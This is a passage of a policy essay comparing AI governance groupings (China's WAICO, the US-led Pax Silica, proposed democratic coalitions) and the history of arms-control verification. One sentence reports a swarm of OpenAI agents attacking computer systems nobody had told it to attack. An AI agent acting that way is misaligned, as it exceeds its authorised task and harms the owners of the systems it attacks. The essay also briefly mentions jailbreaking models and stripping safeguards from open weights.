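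On 6 November China became the first country to ratify the agreement. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) printed the legislature's one-sentence decision without the agreement itself, whose text does not appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't check its articles on membership and accession, which presumably settle who may apply, who approves applications and whether the members can suspend a member. They also don't know the voting rules or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Three days after ratification, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join and said China would work to get the organisation running, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

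For now, a government seems able to join WAICO by sending someone to sign. Taiwan is surely an exception, because China regards it as a province and would host any signing ceremony. The reference to the UN Charter could in theory support a human-rights criterion, as a similar clause could at the IAEA. But WAICO clearly doesn't read it that way, since Belarus was among its first signatories and it accepted Iran and Sudan about two weeks later.

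### Fifteen AI bodies and their entry rules

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to place the organisation among its competitors a month before anyone had signed. They took fifteen AI bodies, agreements and laws and classified each by how it limits who may take part. They also scored how strongly its founding text or statement of purpose stresses seven broad principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined the marks for five of them into an index:

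orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2.0, the lowest possible result, so it must have received 0 for sovereignty, development and openness, and 1 each for rights and safety (0 − 2). WAICO's score of +2.0 could come from several combinations, such as 1 each for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and 0 for rights (3 − 1).

| Who may take part | Bodies and instruments, with orientation score |
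|---|---|
| Any state | WAICO (+2.0), China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 (+1.5), UNESCO recommendation (+1.0), UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel (0.0) |
| States in one region | African Union strategy (+1.5), guide of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN (0.0), EU AI Act (−2.0) |
| A club | BRICS statement (+2.0), Seoul summit declaration (−0.5), Bletchley summit declaration (−1.0) |
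| States with certain capabilities | OECD AI Principles (−1.0) |
| States with shared values | GPAI (−1.0), International Network of AI Safety Institutes (−1.0), G7 Hiroshima Process (−1.5), Council of Europe convention (−1.5) |

The four bodies that select members by shared values all lean towards rights and safety, while none of the four open to any state does. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO's design combines three features that no established body offers together: membership for any sovereign state, no values test, and an agenda centred on development. On their map, only China's own 2023 initiative is close to WAICO, and it was a declaration with no organisation behind it.

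The gap Guey and colleagues describe is narrower than it looks. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to any state and scores +1.0, half a point below the 2023 initiative. That difference is one step on one principle, so a second coder could easily have given both texts the same score. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether different coders would agree. They also leave out the ITU, which has universal membership and works on the digital divide, because they consider it a technical agency and not a general body for governing AI.

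Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro, and China and Brazil both later signed the agreement. That is a reason to want other coders, though it doesn't make the coding wrong. The team scored WAICO from speeches and plans, and some of the other bodies from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. They took GPAI's entry rule from its 2020 founding statement, in which members spoke of "shared democratic values", but GPAI has since admitted Saudi Arabia.

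The table also has some encouraging evidence for drafters who want a body concerned with safety but open to China. The Bletchley declaration scores −1.0, the same as GPAI, and China signed it. A text can therefore put safety first without a values test for signatories, at least when it is a declaration that imposes few obligations.

### The predictions and the roster

Guey and colleagues stated three expectations that readers could check once WAICO had members. One was that most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies. The 38 signatories fit this well, with a few exceptions such as Brunei, which is rich from oil and gas. No western European or North American government has signed.

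They also expected no political or values-based condition on membership. Nobody outside can confirm this without the text of the agreement, but the roster makes it very likely. Brazil and Indonesia elect their presidents, Vietnam, Laos and Cuba are one-party states, and Brunei is an absolute monarchy, so it is hard to think of a political criterion that all of them would meet.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that few countries would belong to both WAICO and GPAI, but did not say how many would count against the prediction. At least two countries, Brazil and Serbia, belong to both, which is surely few out of 38.

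Several of the governments joining WAICO are also seeking to join organisations that apply political criteria. Brazil and Indonesia are negotiating to join the OECD, while Serbia and Georgia are candidates for the EU. Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which includes a duty to protect judicial independence. These governments evidently see no conflict between these commitments and joining WAICO, which doesn't examine its members' politics. Neither side has made them choose, since WAICO's founders don't ask for exclusive loyalty and neither the EU nor the OECD has a rule against belonging to a Chinese-led AI body.

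### What WAICO's members get

WAICO has announced few concrete benefits so far. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová lists what Xi Jinping has promised: AI training and seminars for developing countries, cooperation centres with other regions, and an AI system for weather warnings. She notes that outsiders know little about how the organisation will work or who will pay for it. From the evidence so far, she thinks it mostly groups together projects that China was already running with individual countries.

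Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so a country can download and run a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek without joining WAICO. Membership adds help in using such models, and perhaps some say in the rules.

Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Guey and colleagues also think this is its most likely role, and call it "a caucus with an address". China already has some experience of this kind of coordination. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development, with support from a group of friendly countries that China chairs jointly with Zambia. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not yet backed China's proposed institutions. But two months later 29 governments signed an agreement, though they do not necessarily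 share China's views on censorship or surveillance.

That possibility worries Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression. In the CEIAS collection, he argues that institutions shape practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, even when nobody adopts their declarations. Even without replacing other forums, WAICO could help Beijing make state control of information look normal, and its members could then carry that view into more influential bodies. China also promotes the principle of digital sovereignty alongside WAICO. In a July 2026 position paper for a UN meeting, quoted by Stanciuc, it stated that countries "should respect each other's digital sovereignty" and choose their own paths in developing technology. A government could cite this principle against outside complaints about its police cameras, much as Soviet diplomats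 cited Principle VI of the Helsinki Final Act.

Some studies have found that leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. Blablová suggests that WAICO could encourage better testing before its members adopt Chinese models, but no one has announced a duty to test, report or admit inspectors. WAICO shows that China can attract many governments to a body with no political criterion, but it is no evidence that those governments, or China itself, would accept demanding technical conditions.

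### Pax Silica's trusted partners

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a handful of countries. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States had to win the AI race in innovation, market share and supply chains. He said opponents were using other countries' dependence on those supply chains as a leash.

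A country joins by signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a non-binding text of about a page and a half. The signatories agree to cooperate on everything from mineral refining to frontier models, to reduce "excessive dependencies", and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. They want suppliers who are "committed to fair market practices", and they object to overcapacity and dumping, both standard Western complaints about Chinese industry. The declaration does not contain the words "democracy", "human rights" or "China".

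The signatories did not define a trusted partner or set out a procedure for applying. The roster gives a better idea of the rule. In June 2026 The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the EU and twenty countries:

- In Europe: Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- In Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
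- In the Middle East: Israel, Qatar and the UAE
- In the Americas: Argentina, Costa Rica and the United States

Pax Silica had about two dozen members by August. Most are democracies, but a democracy test would have kept out Qatar and the UAE, where hereditary rulers govern, and Kazakhstan, where no real opposition party may compete for power. The other members want the Gulf states' cheap energy and enormous investment funds, and the minerals from Kazakhstan that chipmakers need.

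Useful assets can't be the whole explanation, because China has more of almost all of them. It refines most of the world's rare earths and has its own frontier developers. Taiwan is missing from the list too, despite its chip industry, presumably because the members do not formally recognise it as a state. A country seems to need both something to contribute and a government that Washington is willing to treat as a partner. Of the four applicants to the imaginary inspection agency, Norway, India and the UAE have joined Pax Silica, and China is the rival it was set up against. A democracy test would have divided the four quite differently.

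This resembles the advantage that Davis found for American allies in the OECD, whose members said they were looking for like-minded countries. But the founders of Pax Silica never claimed to be selecting democracies, so the charge of hypocrisy that Ireland's Frederick Boland made over Franco's Spain does not apply to them.

### Conditions on chips in the Gulf

The United States does impose conditions on its Gulf partners, but they concern chip exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided that it met strict security and reporting requirements. These requirements were terms of the export approval, not of membership in Pax Silica, but they are an example of technical conditions that an absolute monarchy was willing to accept in return for something it badly wanted.

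The main American worry was that China would get the chips or remote access to them. Software can help with the first problem by checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Nvidia had built an optional tool for locating chips by the end of 2025. An inspector could use this method to confirm that a chip was still near Abu Dhabi, but not to find out what it was computing, so tracking doesn't address the fear that the chips will be used for repression.

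American critics of the Gulf deals mostly wanted stricter technical terms. When President Donald Trump announced the first deals in May 2025, two members of Congress raised concerns about China without asking for democratic reform in the Gulf. Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the Senate, complained that nobody had explained how the Gulf governments would keep the chips from China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, warned that Beijing could exploit new deals made without a new rule on chip exports.

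There is also a case for clearer criteria. In January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Many governments, including some in the EU, had disliked it, but each could look up which group it was in. A country that wants to become one of Pax Silica's "trusted partners" has to work out for itself what would qualify it. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China, and leaves open whether the coalition will work.

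### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

On 25 June 2026, thirty-five countries signed a separate American text, the AI Opportunity Statement. It is looser than the Pax Silica Declaration because its signatories express only a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica the same month, the first country in Central Asia to do so. In July its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groupings, neither of which barred its members from joining the other. Belonging to both suited Kazakhstan because it borders China and Russia and sells minerals to any willing buyer.

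On 14 August, Reuters described a draft State Department letter telling all thirty-five signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to both camps. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters did not name China. They called signing the Pax Silica Declaration a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription".

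The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change the wording first. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter. Kazakhstan had not publicly left either grouping when the report appeared.

If the United States did adopt this rule, it would be imposing a condition about membership of WAICO, not about how a state governs itself or builds AI. Kazakhstan would fail as long as it remained a member, even if it held free elections, stopped tracking its critics and opened every data centre to inspectors. It could pass by leaving WAICO without making any of these changes. The rule would not encourage reform and might even discourage it, because a government that has given up Chinese training and investment to please Washington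 may expect some leniency in return.

The threat is also weaker than it looks because countries have an alternative, just as the EU's threats were weaker when candidates had another offer. Basu argues that developing countries should not have to choose between Chinese expansion and what he calls the Trump administration's "unpredictable mercantilism". Blablová points out that sudden changes in American policy, such as the brief period in 2026 when foreigners needed export licences to use Anthropic's models, may make China look like the steadier partner. A country asked to give up one supplier will want assurance that the other won't suddenly cut it off.

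### The San Francisco Declaration

In November the United States got a smaller group of partners to promise more. The State Department announced that ten governments had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Sputnik's *美國與其他九個國家簽署保護人工智能技術的宣言* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Early reports listed only nine because they left out Singapore.

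The signatories will treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. This covers software, materials and know-how, as well as the ports, power supplies and communication networks that production depends on. They also promised to better protect AI technologies whose illegal transfer could give another state a military or intelligence advantage, according to InternetUA's *Дев'ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes.

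The accord is closer than the original Pax Silica Declaration to a set of technical duties, since members will have to identify which technologies and facilities are sensitive and coordinate how they guard them. An authoritarian state can meet these stricter terms, and two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the UAE, were among the first to sign. Several of the most democratic members, including Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, had not signed at that point, and neither had the European Commission, though Helberg expected them all to follow within a week. A delay of a few days or weeks should not be given much weight, but it does show that the form of government did not decide who signed first.

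The signing came just before Trump met Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, responded with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which still counted nine partners besides the United States. The headline's complaint is partly fair, because no change in Chinese safety rules or market practices would plausibly have got China an invitation. But the United States could probably join WAICO if it wanted to, since Chinese officials keep saying that everyone is welcome.

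But an open invitation makes little difference to membership if the other side will never accept it. American developers remain outside WAICO and Chinese developers remain outside Pax Silica, so neither grouping as it stands could authorise inspectors to visit data centres in both countries. The two governments would have to agree on a separate body, and a rule against belonging to both groupings would make it harder for countries like Kazakhstan to help them reach that agreement.

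## The proposed coalition of democracies on AI

Pax Silica admits governments that Washington trusts and finds useful, regardless of how they treat their citizens. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a grouping with more demanding criteria in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He called on democracies to form a global coalition that builds AI "according to their common values". Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety testing, defend each other against hostile uses of AI and help spread its economic benefits. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards.

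Anthropic has a commercial interest in this plan. Its Chinese competitors offer cheaper models, and tighter chip controls would hold them back. The company also filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This interest is a reason to compare Anthropic's claims about China with those of other sources where possible, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

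### Chips for Peace

The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published a more detailed design two years before. The title of O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) recalls President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which helped to bring about the IAEA. Members would make three commitments:

- They regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, and monitor the largest computing providers to enforce them.
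- They share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with poorer members, for example through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- They work together to keep non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

Each commitment supports the others. Poorer countries have a reason to accept the safety rules because they get benefits in return, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting those rules. A central organisation would set the standards, governments would write them into their own law, and inspectors or fellow members would check compliance. The organisation could expel a government that broke the rules, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe also saw a risk that a country might collect chips or model weights as benefits, then leave and keep them.

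Others made similar proposals that year. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". In December, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI.

### What an entrant would have to accept

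Neither O'Keefe nor Amodei says that a state must be a democracy to join. O'Keefe expects democracies to form the core because they control the chip supply, but he would open membership to most states that keep the three commitments. He does not settle whether to restrict it to democracies. His entry conditions are therefore technical, apart from a duty to take part in export controls.

Amodei would start with "ideologically aligned democracies" and gradually welcome countries that are less aligned but willing to meet the standards. One of those standards is a human-rights criterion. Members must reject AI-powered repression and have safeguards similar to the ones he proposes for the United States:

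- Autonomous weapons answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers, and do not blindly follow orders.
- The government does not use fully autonomous weapons against its own population.
- The police and security agencies cannot get round privacy law by buying people's data from companies and analysing it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government can use AI at least as capable as the government's.

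Formally, these are all limits on what a state does, so a monarchy could accept them. But the safeguard on autonomous weapons comes close to a political criterion, because a court order can restrain their use only if judges can rule against the government. China, where the Communist Party controls the courts, could not actually meet it. Amodei does not say who would judge whether an applicant had met the standards, or what would happen to a member that abandoned them later.

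### The argument from leverage over chips

Anthropic set out much of the reasoning a month before Amodei's essay. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is a policy paper on how the United States and its allies could keep their lead over China. It contains no plan for a membership body and so asks nothing of an entrant. Together with Amodei's essay, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Powerful AI greatly strengthens whoever holds it.
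2. Autocracies would use it for repression.
3. Democracies control the chips needed to build it.
4. Democracies should therefore set the rules first, and then offer other countries access on terms.

To support the claim about strength, Amodei asks readers to imagine a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million on military strategy, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers before a better model yields a single drone. This is a good objection to treating a lead of a few months as decisive, but it is weaker against a lead of several years, because AI that far ahead could presumably speed up the factories too.

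The claim about repression is that dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and AI could do more of that work without the risk that someone refuses an order out of conscience. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. This premise is probably the best supported, though it also applies to democracies. Amodei proposed his safeguards because he thinks an elected government could misuse the same tools.

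O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies held more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain by value. That share includes Taiwan's chip factories and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print advanced chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

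Yet Chinese developers have stayed fairly close with a small fraction of the chips. Anthropic attributes this partly to their talent but mostly to gaps in the controls. Smugglers bring chips into China, and American prosecutors have charged three people over servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also rent computing power in Southeast Asia, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. And they copy American models by distillation, collecting a model's answers, often through thousands of fake accounts, and training another model on them. If Anthropic is right, Washington could widen the gap by closing these routes, but tighter controls would achieve less than Anthropic hopes if Chinese engineers have mainly learned to make better use of limited computing power. Executives at leading Chinese labs name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint,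 which supports Anthropic's view.

The United States has already weakened the coalition's offer by selling chips to the UAE on security conditions alone. The coalition would now be asking the UAE to limit its surveillance in return for chips it already receives.

A coalition of democracies could admit Taiwan as a founding member, which no UN agency can do, but this would make it much harder for China to join later.

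### How Amodei's position on China changed

In May, Anthropic supported safety talks with Chinese experts "when possible" and argued that the talks would go best if the United States had a large lead. In June, Amodei said he hoped the whole world would eventually join the coalition, but he wanted democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" governments that remained committed to repression.

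By September, Amodei was more worried about the speed of AI development itself, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies take in outside evaluators, that democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In describing that last step, he mentions the difficulty of verifying compliance but does not ask authoritarian governments to change how they treat their people.

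*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay Amodei still asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a new hotline for the US and Chinese governments to report AI incidents to each other, but called a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. In December he said he would back a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

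So Amodei changed his position on negotiating with China but not on supplying it with chips. In effect, he now has a human-rights criterion for countries that want to share the coalition's chips and a technical condition for an agreement on the pace of AI. The two are consistent, since chips could equip a police state in a way that a mutual limit on pace could not. But under this plan China would accept limits on its developers and receive only American restraint in return, with no relief from the chip controls.

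Beijing's first response was hostile. The foreign ministry called the September essay fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese state media would probably have attacked any essay that recommended chip controls, so these reactions are weak evidence of what Beijing might accept in private.

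### Dangers outside the coalition

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, answered the June essay within days in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). He agrees with Amodei about the scale of the danger and about giving governments the power to block unsafe models, but disagrees with the international half of the plan. He argues that a pathogen designed with AI's help would infect people in every country, whatever their governments' alliances. Regulators therefore need to see what is happening wherever the risk arises, and a coalition can do this only in countries that already trust each other.

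Amodei's defenders can reply that the coalition would also reduce the danger from countries outside it, because a country without chips can't train the most dangerous models. This argument holds for most countries but is weakest for China, which already has capable developers, many of whom publish their models' weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, so a single release in China could undo careful testing in the United States. By September, Amodei had partly conceded Ryan's point, since his plan for global coordination makes sense only if the coalition can't deal with the risk alone.

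Ryan's model is the nuclear system, which governments designed "for rivals as well as friends". The comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because that system exempts the recognised nuclear powers from full inspections. Ryan also wants a body with UN involvement to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Neither the United States nor China has accepted such outside authority over its nuclear weapons. He is more persuasive in arguing that governments should start designing verification now, before they agree on anything else. He admits that this is hard, noting that in 2001 the United States walked away from a decade of talks on inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

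### Whether exclusion speeds up the race

Some critics fear that a coalition built to stay ahead of China will push China to develop AI faster. Bauschard thinks Beijing would see a very large American lead as a sign that it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

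*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) gives a glimpse of the mood inside Chinese labs by translating a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within about a year and mourns the loss, but he sees no point in slowing down because other companies would build the same models anyway. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post is vivid evidence of distrust but weaker evidence that exclusion causes the race, because Liu's reason for carrying on would apply equally to rivals within one country.

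Anthropic argues the opposite, that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because companies with a rival just behind them release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. Both sides may be right, since a comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful but pushes the follower to cut corners. Whether the lead makes the world safer then depends on how dangerous the follower's models are. Anthropic itself describes Chinese safety practice as poor, reporting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025.

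Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, raises a narrower problem in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it authoritarian and a "grave danger", and suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose. Amodei could do that without giving anything up, including the chip controls. But Washington and Moscow insulted each other throughout the Cold War and still signed arms agreements, so the wording is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

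### Whether the United States would pass

According to Amodei, the United States lacks some of the safeguards that members "must have". American agencies can legally buy data that people have shared with private companies and use it for mass analysis. No law bans fully autonomous weapons from domestic policing, so he proposes one. If the coalition applied its human-rights criterion strictly from the first day, it would have to exclude the United States, its intended leader.

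The coalition would not exclude the United States, because it would then have few chips to offer. The founders could instead give every member, including the United States, the same deadline to change its laws. Members would then have to meet the criterion after joining, and the others would have to decide what to do if Congress missed the deadline. An applicant like the UAE could reasonably ask for the same grace period.

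Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, criticizes Amodei's safeguards on different grounds. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but let democracies use them against foreign enemies. Yao and Guo see this as a concession to the Trump administration and argue that a policy meant to protect humanity would apply everywhere. Amodei replies that a country under attack, such as Ukraine, has a legitimate need for such weapons. That is a serious reason, but governments outside the coalition will notice that the rule protects the citizens of member countries and not their own.

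Yao and Guo also accuse Anthropic of proposing safety tests that would burden start-ups and universities more than the company itself. They overstate their case. According to The Decoder, the detailed rules that Anthropic published with the essay cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups and no university would meet these criteria.

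Their most telling example dates from 12 June, just after Amodei published his essay, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, even Anthropic's own employees, and the company had to switch the models off for everyone until July. Britain or Japan would have lost access along with China, so even allies in the coalition could not count on a steady supply of American technology.

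### Who writes the rules

Ryan's remaining objection is about legitimacy. The geopolitical part of Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as possible recipients of benefits, even though weak health systems and poor computer security leave many of them badly exposed. Ryan expects them to resist rules that rich countries write without them. He adds that democracies have the most to lose from this, because their authority to make rules depends on letting others take part.

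The objection applies less to O'Keefe, who wanted the countries receiving benefits to say what would attract them and to help shape the whole agreement from the start. Some developing countries could also be founders of a club of democracies. India, Indonesia and Brazil hold competitive elections and could qualify if the coalition scored them generously. The harder cases are countries such as Vietnam and Tanzania, which have joined WAICO without having to answer questions about their police. O'Keefe recognized in 2024 that his scheme might have to compete with Chinese aid offered on easier terms, and it would face that competition now.

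### If China is six months behind, or level

How much of the plan remains viable depends on how far American models lead Chinese ones. Anthropic described the lead as "at least several months" in May 2026. Two later estimates compare models whose weights anyone can download, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models on the market. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculated a gap of about three months across a broader set of tests. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and some Chinese companies also keep their best ones closed, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller. It is certainly far below the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to see by 2028.

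If China is six months behind, the coalition can still set the rules first. Its regulators would have about half a year to prepare defences against each new danger before any Chinese lab could reproduce it. They could also slow their own companies, but Amodei argues, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. In November he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, and one would use up the three-month lead that Raschka found.

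That calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep moving at the same speed while the Americans wait. If they depend on distillation as heavily as Anthropic believes, they would run short of new American models to copy and would slow down too. In that case, democracies could wait longer than Amodei's rule suggests.

If China is level with the coalition in AI, the coalition can no longer set rules before China has the technology, and by Amodei's rule it could not slow down at all without Beijing's agreement. It would keep some leverage, because a country needs chips both to train a model and to run millions of copies of it. It would lose that leverage if China learned to make enough chips of its own, and O'Keefe warned that Chips for Peace would then be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". The coalition could still use a human-rights criterion to decide which smaller countries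 received its chips, but insisting on it for China would leave one of the two leading AI powers under no common safety rules.

Waiting for that moment would be a poor strategy because the United States would have less to bargain with by then. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement that locks it into second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get an agreement that binds both sides. This threat works only if the United States is willing to ease off when China agrees. Amodei's policy rules that out because it would keep chip restrictions in place whatever China does about safety.

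## Arms control in closed states: does verification need a free press and whistleblowers?

A deal that bound both American and Chinese AI developers would achieve little if one side could break it in secret. Supporters of a political criterion can argue that this danger is greater with closed countries. A serious violation involves many people, and in an open country one of them can go to a journalist, a court or a member of parliament and expect to stay out of prison. In a closed country nobody dares, so the government can sign a treaty, cheat, and show inspectors only what it wants them to see. On this argument, a democracy test is a practical way to catch cheating, and an agency that admitted China on technical conditions would have to do without it.

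The argument holds only if people in open states do speak up and inspectors cannot do the same job in closed states. The history of arms control offers some evidence on both points.

### Rotblat's citizen reporters

The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, asked in *Societal Verification* (1993) how a world without nuclear weapons could be sure that no government had kept a few. He thought that catching 90 to 95 percent of violations was good enough for other weapons, but that a handful of hidden nuclear warheads would let a government blackmail everyone else. He therefore proposed societal verification, in which citizens, journalists, employees or defectors detect violations that inspectors and instruments miss.

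Rotblat's main tool was a treaty clause requiring each member to pass a law that gave its citizens the right and the duty to report suspected violations to an international authority. The idea went back to the 1950s. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had wanted rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved false. Rotblat preferred to rely on conscience, and he wanted scientists to watch for colleagues who changed jobs or stopped publishing without explanation.

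In a 1958 poll in six countries, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons, compared with 69 percent of other respondents. This is some evidence that people would cooperate, but all six countries were democracies, and respondents risked nothing by telling a pollster they would report.

Rotblat tried to answer this difficulty with the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq. If Iraq refused to join, other states would treat the refusal as a sign that it wanted the bomb. If it joined, it would have to accept international monitoring offices on its territory, where Iraqis could report what they knew, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This seems too hopeful, since the secret police could watch who went in. Rotblat also thought the authority should ignore anonymous reports to discourage hoaxes, but only anonymous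 reports would have been at all safe for Iraqis to make.

Later writers have broadened the term. *Redefining Societal Verification*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, applies it to social media analysis and commercial satellite images as well. An amateur in another country can study these without anyone inside the suspected state taking a risk, so this broader form of verification depends much less on that state's politics.

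### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The strongest example supporting the argument that verification needs a free press and whistleblowers is the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of a new Soviet programme, based on genetic engineering, to about the year the Soviet Union signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian organisation. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*), so many people could have revealed the programme.

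In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with, although better information might have saved lives. News of the outbreak reached the West that autumn, and American officials suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory.

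In 1988 two Soviet doctors presented the cover story to American specialists, with figures for 96 patients, most of whom had supposedly eaten bad meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Meselson had been asking for years to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. He got there in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union broke up.

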